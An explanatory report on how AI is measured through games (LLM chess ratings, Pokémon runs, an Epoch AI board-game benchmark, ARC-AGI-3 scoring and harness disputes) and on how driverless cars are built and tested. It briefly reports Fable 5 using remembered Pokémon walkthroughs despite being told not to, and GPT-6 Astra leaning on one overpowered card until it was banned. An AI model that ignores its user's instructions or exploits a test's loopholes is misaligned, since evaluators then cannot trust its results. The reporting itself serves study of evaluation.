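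Such a ranking does not show how strong the models are by human standards. *LLM Chess* (2025) therefore tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moves at random, then matched some of the best against a chess engine with adjustable strength. This gives them an Elo rating, the scale chess players use. The rating predicts a player's average result, counting a draw as half a win:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

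A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

Different leaderboards can give the same model very different chess ratings. In July 2026 the site ChessBench rated Gemini 3.1 Pro, its best model, at 1149, according to the summary *chessbench-llm-failures* (2026). Another leaderboard, listed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, had rated it at 1869 in April. If both used the same scale, a player rated 1869 would score about 98% against one rated 1149. On the human scale, 1149 would be a casual player and 1869 a strong club player, so these ratings don't establish even roughly how well the model plays. Both are far below the level of chess engines.

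Illegal moves are easier to interpret. ChessBench multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. The best model scores 0.915. Neither share can exceed 1, so at most 8.5% of its games can contain an illegal move. For weaker leading models, the limit is 30–35%. These models can state the rules of chess correctly, so the most likely cause is that they lose track of where the pieces are. A harness that listed the legal moves would hide this problem without fixing it.

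Game Arena added Werewolf and a two-player form of poker in February 2026. Both involve hidden information, which chess does not. In Werewolf, a team of villagers tries to identify the secret werewolves among the players through conversation, and each model has to play both honest and deceitful roles. The Gemini 3 models led in Werewolf too, but all the players were language models, so this does not show how they would do against people.

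### Tests across many games

Results from one famous game are weak evidence of broad ability, so researchers have also built suites of games. BALROG (2024) tests long-range reasoning. VideoGameBench (2025) has models play old commercial games in real time from raw screenshots. The best model at launch completed 0.48% of the benchmark, according to Hu, and no model got past 0.9% of *Pokémon Crystal*.

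In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) set out to build a suite of games that would not become outdated. They collected thousands of popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, selected 100 that suit a few minutes' play, and had Claude write a simple version of each. People tried these versions and asked for corrections. The researchers keep 90% of the games private so that developers cannot train on them, and they plan to continue adding more.

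For the human baseline, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 had the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second so that the model could choose its next actions. The models also kept notes, and in many cases they took at least 20 minutes of real time to play.

Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100 and counted any result below 1 as 1. They then combined the games with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single failure lowers the result a great deal. For example, a model that scores 200, 50 and 1 in three games has an ordinary average of about 84, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 10,000, or about 22.

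The best model scored 8.5, but performance relative to people varied widely between games. In 30–40% of the games, models made almost no progress, and in most of the others they reached 10–30% of the human score. They beat the median person in a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores describe the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

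### Vision, memory and speed

A model may play badly because it misreads the picture, loses track of what has happened, or reacts too slowly. Several experiments help tell these causes apart.

Zhang removed the pictures from Gemini's input during part of the *Pokémon Blue* run, and it played about as well as before. The harness was already supplying the information it needed as text, so poor vision cannot explain its remaining mistakes. Models also make illegal moves in chess played through text, which requires no vision. But vision was an obstacle for earlier models playing from the screen, and Gemini struggled to use the raw picture, according to Google's report. Now that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have completed *FireRed* from screenshots, vision is no longer the main barrier in games with simple graphics.

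The evidence on memory is stronger. When Gemini's record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, although Google's report calls this observation anecdotal. Notes can make performance worse. In one of Hu's early tests, a small model wrote that it could not move in any direction, then relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns.

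Newer models use notes better than older ones. According to Hu, Anthropic has reported that an older Claude model filled 31 files in 14,000 steps of *Pokémon* while stuck in the second town, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had ten well-organised files and three badges after the same number of steps. Anthropic isolated the effect of notes more clearly in the card game *Slay the Spire* by running the same models with and without saved files. The files improved Fable 5's results three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Harnesses also affect results. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old history.

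Speed explains only part of how well models play. AI GameStore pauses the game for the model, and its models still did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, which need little quick coordination, as in the suite overall. Their lowest scores came in games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. In the *Emerald* competition, the game kept running while models reasoned. One team finished in only 649 steps, against the winner's 1,608, but came fifth because each step took so long.

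### How far walkthroughs explain success

*Pokémon* players have been writing guides for decades, and language models have almost certainly trained on many of them. Hu found clear signs of this in Fable 5's logs. On turn 78 of *FireRed*, the model wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, 141 turns before the parcel first came up in the game. The on-screen text was in Chinese, but the notes used the English names of towns and characters. The model evidently relied on what it remembered of *Pokémon* even though Hu had instructed it not to.

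Hu then tried the same model and harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, which is set in another region. In 763 turns, with several restarts, the model never got past one early road. Hu concludes that Fable 5 plays well where its memory of the guides is detailed. That may be right, but *Crystal* is also well documented. The model understood the ledges that blocked its way but failed to find the route through, and poor vision or bad luck could equally explain that failure.

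A later run fits Hu's explanation better. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), Hu reports that the model won the first badge after about 1,110 turns and wrote down several events before they happened, including a fight in a wood it had not yet entered. Throughout the run, the model's notes referred to the game as *Ruby*, the companion version with nearly the same story. Hu had also changed the harness to give the model more freedom over its notes and button presses, and thinks this accounts for most of the extra speed.

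Remembered guides cannot fully explain Fable 5's progress, because earlier models presumably trained on them too and still got lost. Even with a guide that places the next gym to the north, a model must still steer its character around a tree. Fable 5 differs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly in its ability to carry out a plan for tens of hours. Memory can also mislead a model. When Hu ran an open model on *Crystal*, it described itself as standing in the laboratory from the start of *Red* and *Blue*, although *Crystal* begins in a different region. Google's report suggests that Gemini made fewer false statements when it was instructed to play as a complete newcomer.

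Games that a model cannot have memorised are a better test of this. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's training cutoff. This is useful evidence, although knowing the first game helps in playing the second.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, based its benchmark *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* on a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is fairly obscure, has no time limit, and consists almost entirely of cards, so vision matters little. A model gets the rulebook, plays the opening part of the game ten times and keeps notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts.

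At first, practice didn't improve the models' scores, which stayed flat even over 30 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026). Models chased objectives recklessly and lost cards to "fatigue", which shortens each day in the game. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also kept choosing similar decks instead of trying others. A guide with an expert's advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed one later helped more. So the models lacked knowledge of the game, but they also used what they knew poorly.

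Epoch AI then recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, 13 of whom finished. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average scored above the median person and have occasionally matched the best. Astra's first results relied heavily on one very powerful card, which the top human player had also exploited. Epoch AI banned the card and now publishes scores without it.

Practice has also begun to help. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score with ten playthroughs to its score with only two. By October 2026, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. But the models had the rulebook from the start, so they did not have to discover how the game works.

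## New games with no stated rules: the ARC-AGI-3 test

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 is new, and the player is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs to work them out and win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, launched the benchmark in March 2026. It tests intelligence in Chollet's sense, which is efficiency at acquiring new skills. It also comes close to the "really general game playing" that Genesereth and Björnsson did not expect anyone to work on soon.

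The foundation's earlier benchmarks used static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the 2019 version and about 300 seconds for one from the 2025 version. Language models improved greatly at both, and the foundation believes they had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as bare numbers and called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the benchmark uses but did not appear in the prompt.

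### How a game works

On each turn the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. A person sees the grid as a picture, while a language model usually gets it as text, with a number for each cell. The model's prompt contains instructions for replying but almost no information about the game: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

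Anyone can play 25 of the games on the foundation's website. In one of them, code-named ls20, the grid looks like a maze from above. A player who tries the keys finds that four of them move a small block and that walls stop it. A bar gets shorter with every move, and when it runs out, the player loses one of three lives. One corner of the screen shows a small pattern, and a box in the maze contains a similar one.

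At first the block cannot enter the box. When it crosses a certain tile, the pattern in the corner turns. Once the two patterns match, the block can enter the box, and the level ends. Later levels add tiles that change the pattern's shape or colour, so the player has to plan a route that visits the right tiles before the bar runs out.

The designers make the first level of each game easy so it serves as a tutorial. Random key presses win the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 attempts. For later levels, the designers required that random key presses win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

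The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The designers tried to make every game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

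The test has 135 games. Besides the 25 public ones, the foundation uses 55 to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for a competition. These 110 hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The foundation calls the first hidden set "semi-private" because the companies' computers receive its games during testing, which creates a small risk of leaks.

### The scoring formula

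The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. The technical report defines it in three steps:

Level score: S(l, e) = min(1.15, h(l, e) / a(l, e))²

Game score: E(e) = min( [w(1) + … + w(k)] / [w(1) + … + w(n)], [w(1) × S(1, e) + … + w(n) × S(n, e)] / [w(1) + … + w(n)] )

Total score: T = (1 / |D|) × Σ E(e), summed over every game e in D

- **h(l, e)** is the human baseline, the number of actions a typical successful person needed for level l of game e.
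- **a(l, e)** is the number of actions the system took.
- **w(l)** is the weight of the level, which equals its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1.
- **n** is the number of levels in the game, and **k** is the number the system completed. Levels it did not complete score 0.
- **D** is the set of games, and **|D|** is how many there are.

Suppose a system completes the first four levels of a five-level game:

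| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.63. Dividing by the total weight, 15, gives a game score of 44%. The formula also caps the score at 67% (10/15) because the system did not finish the last level, but 44% is below that cap.

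Squaring makes the score fall quickly. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, at which point it could earn at most 4%.

Only actions in the game count. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level counts as an action, but thinking and running code do not.

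The foundation's documents give different limits on the bonus for beating the baseline. The formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.32. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score itself to 1.15. Under that limit, the result in the example would be 43%.

Either way, good play on some levels can make up for slower play on others. Under the formula, a system that earns the full bonus on the first four levels of this game could take about two-thirds more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%. A score of 100% therefore doesn't always mean that a system matched the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says it does.

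### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The foundation tested more than 450 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game the person finished. Nobody mentioned AI to the participants, who had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. About ten people tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The baseline was the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two counts when an even number of people completed the level.

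At launch the baseline was the second-best player's result. The foundation changed this in April because one lucky choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach by good reasoning. It also introduced the bonus for beating the baseline. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, enough to reorder the models at the bottom of the scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro led at launch with 0.37%, as The Decoder reported then, and Claude Opus 4.6 led the revised results with 0.50%.

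The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish all of them. Across the 25 public games, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 testers finished r11l, but only two of 12 finished sp80 and two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

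The baseline is also more demanding than "median human" suggests, because it excludes people who gave up on a level. For example, three people reached the last level of sp80, and the baseline there is the slower of the two who finished it. But testers had little time and stood to gain only $5 from finishing a hard game, so some might have done better with more time or a larger reward.

### Scores on the hidden games

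The table shows results on the 55 semi-private games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises older history.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
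| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Progress was slow at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the test's launch, also scored below 1%. Scores with the standard harness then rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

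ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Even its lower score, 62.7%, is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, although that estimate is for the easier public games. So by September, the best model probably outscored the average person on this test with either harness.

Faisal (2026) gives the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026* and describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported the same result in November. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points with the standard harness, but Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so the results do not show which model would do better with its memory preserved.

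RHAE does not measure cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 per finished game, since they finished about nine per session. More thinking can save money. In the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer moves when it thought longer about each one.

### Why memory between moves matters

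A language model retains information from one request to the next only if the harness sends it again. Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write out long private reasoning before replying. In July, OpenAI investigated why Sol scored so badly on simple two-dimensional puzzles when it had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. It found that the standard harness was deleting this reasoning after every action, so the model received its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them.

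In ls20, for example, a model might reason at length that a tile turns the pattern, then reply only that it is moving left. On the next turn, it would see the block one step further left and have to work out the reason for the move again.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 grids. Level 6 of vc33, another public game, takes people about 50 actions, so the start of a level could drop out of the history before the model reached the end.

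OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings used in OpenAI's products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other replaces old history with a summary when space runs out. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

Preserved reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from the better record of the game. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues won the foundation's first prize for a paper with a similar approach, in which they gave a model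 its complete history and let it search that history with code.

### Writing the rules as a program

Several groups went further in July and had models turn a game's rules into software. Their harnesses reached 99% or more on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema. The model works roughly like this:

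1. It decides which groups of cells are objects and what it needs to keep track of, such as the block's position in ls20.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change the grid.
3. It checks the program against the moves it has already made. If the program gets one wrong, the model corrects it.
4. It searches inside the program for a series of actions that wins the level, then plays them in the real game. If something unexpected happens, it goes back and revises the rules.

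CadiaPlayer, the General Game Playing champion, also tried out moves in simulation, but the organisers gave it the rules, whereas here the model has to discover them. The approach suits RHAE very well because only moves made in the actual game count towards the score. A system that has written a correct program can try a million routes through a maze in simulation before choosing one to use.

*Schema* (2026), by Zeng and colleagues, reports scores of 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, on these games, which have 183 levels in total. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result.

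ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where anyone can post results, lists similar systems. The reported scores are 100% for Tycho, at a cost of $2,986, and 99.9% for Retrodict, at $654. Retrodict prevents the model from acting on a theory about the rules until the theory reproduces everything seen so far. Nvidia's NOOA also builds reusable pieces of a world model and saves what it learns in memory or text files.

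These results are weak evidence of general ability, because developers can study the public games as much as they like. To make this point, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them just by replaying human players' moves.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar on its own. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an example from the foundation, in which Astra tracked the game s5i5 with notes such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", shorthand for the level and the position of one of its mechanisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. He found the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the main question was how robust the ability is outside such puzzles.

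### Whether the harness or the model earned the score

OpenAI argues that the standard harness hid what its models could do. OpenAI trains them to keep their reasoning, and its customers use them that way. The people who took the test could also remember what they had been thinking. Chollet has accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he considers it fair to use general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to any customer, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

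Constantin takes the opposite view, that Astra's score came from the harness. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many people did after the launch, because the first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. A fair comparison would be 62.7% against 7.8%.

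The foundation had made a broader case against harnesses in March. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help designed for the task. To support this, the foundation took harnesses that researchers had built after seeing only three of the public games and tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that success with a harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. This example only partly supports that conclusion, because neither game was among the three the researchers had seen, and the harness worked on one of them.

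The foundation's objection is convincing for harnesses that contain strategies for these games. It is much weaker for the provider adapter, which only stores and summarises past events and the model's reasoning. The adapter alone also cannot explain Astra's score, because Sol had much the same help in July and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Most of the difference between the two scores must come from the model.

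Still, the standard harness is useful because it tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, which is part of learning. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can do this well. It makes sense to publish both scores because they measure different things.

Excluding harnesses altogether would not solve the problem, because what counts as part of the model keeps changing. According to the technical report, step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expects other good ideas to be built into models in the same way. Companies can already run tools behind the interface that outsiders use, where the foundation cannot see them.

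Practice on similar games is a more serious problem for treating these scores as evidence of general ability. By September, developers had had the public games for more than five months and could have generated thousands of imitations to train on. The hidden games differ from the public ones partly to make such training less useful. But outsiders cannot check what Astra was trained on, and the foundation already suspects that training on imitations inflated scores on its earlier puzzles.

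### The offline competition

The foundation's yearly competition avoids the risk of leaks because the programs run without an internet connection. For ARC-AGI-3, the programs can use one graphics card for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). These conditions rule out the largest companies' models, so entrants use smaller ones that anyone can download.

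The laboratory Tufa Labs won a trial competition in 2025, which had only three hidden games, with a score of 12.58%. Its program learned which actions would change the picture and tried those first to improve its chances of coming across a win. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the full competition in December 2026, with 72.56%. No one claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize.

In an earlier round that year, Tufa Labs entered an agent that ran a fairly small open model and wrote code as it played. The agent deleted its oldest messages to save space, much as the standard harness does. ARC Prize notes that hand-made tools made this agent perform worse, and that the team credited its gains to better models and to giving them images as well as text.

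*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas about the rules with short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files so that these aren't lost when the model's working memory fills up. Frieder had to compress a model with 176 billion parameters to fit it on the card. The result came from many small improvements.

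These results show that a system can learn most of the hidden games without a leading company's model. But the entrants built their systems for this test, and the foundation tries to discount that kind of preparation on its official leaderboard.

In the same competition, four teams passed 85% on the 2025 version of the older puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

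### What the test leaves out

Nothing in the grid changes until the player acts, so a model can think about a move for ten minutes without losing anything. The foundation designed the games this way to test reasoning rather than reflexes. But a system could score 100% and still be too slow for a game like *StarCraft II*, where the opponent keeps moving.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no other players. Some objects behave as if they had goals, but none of them learns, bluffs or looks for the player's weaknesses. Researchers found KataGo's blind spot only by training an opponent to look for one, and nothing in ARC-AGI-3 would expose that kind of weakness.

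The test also doesn't involve physical control. A key press always registers, and the model receives the exact colour of every cell. A robot reaching for a cup has to estimate where the cup is from an imperfect picture, and its hand may slip.

The games are also short, designed for sessions of about 20 minutes, and each stands alone, so the test does not measure whether a system can build on what it learned a week earlier. Every game has a solution, and the model is told in its prompt that it is trying to win, whereas in ordinary work people often have to decide whether a problem is worth solving at all.

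With scores at 100%, the test can no longer measure improvement in models that use the adapter. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

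## How driverless cars work, how they are tested, and what stops them

Driving involves most of the difficulties that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Traffic keeps moving while the driver thinks, other road users react, and sensors give an imperfect picture of the road. But driving is easier in one respect, because the rules are public and engineers can spend years preparing a car for a single city.

### The DARPA races

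In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Nobody could ride in the vehicle or steer it from a distance. About two hours before the start, each team received the route as a list of points, with the width of the track and a speed limit for each stretch. The list did not mark obstacles, so each vehicle had to detect rocks, ditches and fence posts on its own.

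None of the vehicles in DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge got further than 7.4 miles. The leader, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, ran off the edge of a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again the next year.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles |
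| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, about 4 hours 10 minutes |

In 2005 all but one of the finalists beat Sandstorm's distance from the year before. The teams had had 19 more months to test, and the best had much better software for judging the ground ahead. Stanley's lasers could map the ground reliably only to about 25 metres, which the car covered in a second and a half at its top speed. Its software therefore used camera images of the strip that the lasers had found drivable to learn what drivable ground looked like, then searched the images for similar ground further ahead. This let Stanley drive faster than it could have with lasers alone. Stanford's engineers also tuned its obstacle detection with examples from human driving, assuming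 that any ground a person had driven over was safe.

Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third. Its team relied more on preparation. In the two hours before the start, it had people study the route and set speeds for each part.

The 2007 race added traffic. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic laws and take turns at junctions, merge, park and overtake among other driverless vehicles and cars driven by people. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Two of the finishers, from MIT and Cornell, collided at low speed after each incorrectly predicted what the other would do. Google hired several of the leading engineers from these races for the project it began in 2009 and later renamed Waymo.

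### One decision, step by step

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. A typical system deals with the van as follows:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras show colours and signs, lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures how fast things are moving. Neural networks combine these signals and label what is there, such as a van and an oncoming cyclist.
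2. **Locating the car.** The software matches what the sensors detect against a detailed map that the company made beforehand. This fixes the car's position to within about ten centimetres. Satellite positioning alone can be several metres out, enough to put the car in the wrong lane.
3. **Predicting.** The software estimates what each road user might do over the next few seconds and how likely each possibility is.
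4. **Planning.** It generates several paths, scores them for safety, legality, comfort and progress, and chooses the best.
5. **Acting.** It turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, then starts again with new sensor readings, many times a second.

A small change in one step can reverse the result of another. Suppose waiting behind the van carries a penalty of 3 points for the delay, while overtaking carries a penalty of 1 point, plus 50 more if the van pulls out. If the prediction software estimates a 10% chance that the van will pull out, the expected penalty for overtaking is 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 6, so the car waits. If a new version of the prediction software lowers that estimate to 2%, the expected penalty falls to 2 and the car overtakes, even though the planning software hasn't changed.

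When the system cannot decide, it can stop and ask a person in an office. The worker sees the car's camera pictures and answers a question or suggests a path. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies, explains that these workers generally do not steer or brake. Tesla's workers can, but only at up to 10 mph. One reason workers advise instead of driving remotely is delay. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and a car at 30 mph travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds.

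The other way to build a driving system is to train one network to go straight from camera pictures to steering. Nvidia did this in 2016 with about 72 hours of human driving. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so a network trained only to copy them gets no examples of how to return there. Nvidia therefore added cameras on the left and right of the car. Their pictures looked as though the car had drifted, and the engineers paired them with the steering that would correct it. The trained network could follow a road, but a person still had to change lanes and turn at junctions.

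Tesla now uses a far larger network of this kind, which takes in video from several cameras and controls speed as well as steering. A single network does not lose information between steps, so it could, for example, respond to a cyclist's glance over the shoulder even if no engineer had thought to have glances passed on. But when it makes a mistake, it is much harder to work out why. The two designs have become more alike, because systems with separate steps now use trained networks for most of those steps.

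### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides automated driving into six levels. They describe who is responsible for what:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Controls both | Watches the road constantly |
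| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

A car at a higher level is not necessarily more skilled. A shuttle that drives slowly round one car park without supervision is at Level 4. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" for private cars will attempt most roads, but it is at Level 2 because the owner has to supervise it. Nobody yet offers Level 5, which would combine that wide range with no supervision.

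The "certain conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds in which a driving system is meant to work. In California, a company must get approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it extends the area in which its cars operate, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission, CPUC (2026). Waymo's area in Northern California was the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose until November 2025, according to CBS News, when the DMV approved a much larger one. That approval did not by itself open the whole area to passengers, because the commission also has to allow paid rides and the company has to decide when to start.

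### Tests before public service and why they mislead

California requires companies to test driverless cars in stages. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to carry the public in ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. The required mileage is enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. When the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, it put the company's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in just over four hours.

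#### Counting takeovers

The best-known measure is how far a car drives before its safety driver has to take over. California has collected these figures since 2014. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog lists the results for the year to November 2025 in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company | Test miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
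|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) points out that the test figures are not meant for comparing companies and that they leave out cars running under a full service permit. Zoox, which Amazon owns, appears three times as reliable as Waymo in these figures, but they exclude Waymo's driverless taxi rides in California. The 3.3 million test miles they include for Waymo were less than two weeks' driving for its national fleet at the time.

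Companies also differ in what they report. According to The Robot Report, some count takeovers that were only precautionary, where the software would have handled the situation, and others may not. Cruise reported no takeovers for 2023, the year California suspended its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A company can also improve its average by choosing easier roads. Zoox averaged 177,602 miles per takeover in 2023, almost three times its figure for 2025, and the drop might reflect harder testing just as easily as worse software.

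California is replacing the measure with company reports of system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, including incidents during public service. Sensors can measure hard braking without relying on anyone's judgment, but hard braking isn't always a mistake, since a car should brake hard if a child runs into the road.

#### Replaying recorded drives

Researchers can also test software on recordings. They feed it the sensor data from a real journey, have it predict where the car should go next, and measure how far its prediction is from the path the human driver took. This is cheap and safe, but the software's mistakes don't affect the data it receives next. If it would have drifted half a metre towards the kerb, the recording still continues from the middle of the lane. In a real car, the error would change the pictures that followed.

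In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues at the University of Tübingen measured how much this matters using nuPlan, a benchmark built from real drives that scores driving software out of 100 in three ways. In the first, the software only has to match the human driver's path. In the second, it drives a simulated car while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. In the third, the simulated cars around it react to what it does.

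| Driver | Matching the human path | Driving, others replayed | Driving, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Rule-based planner | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

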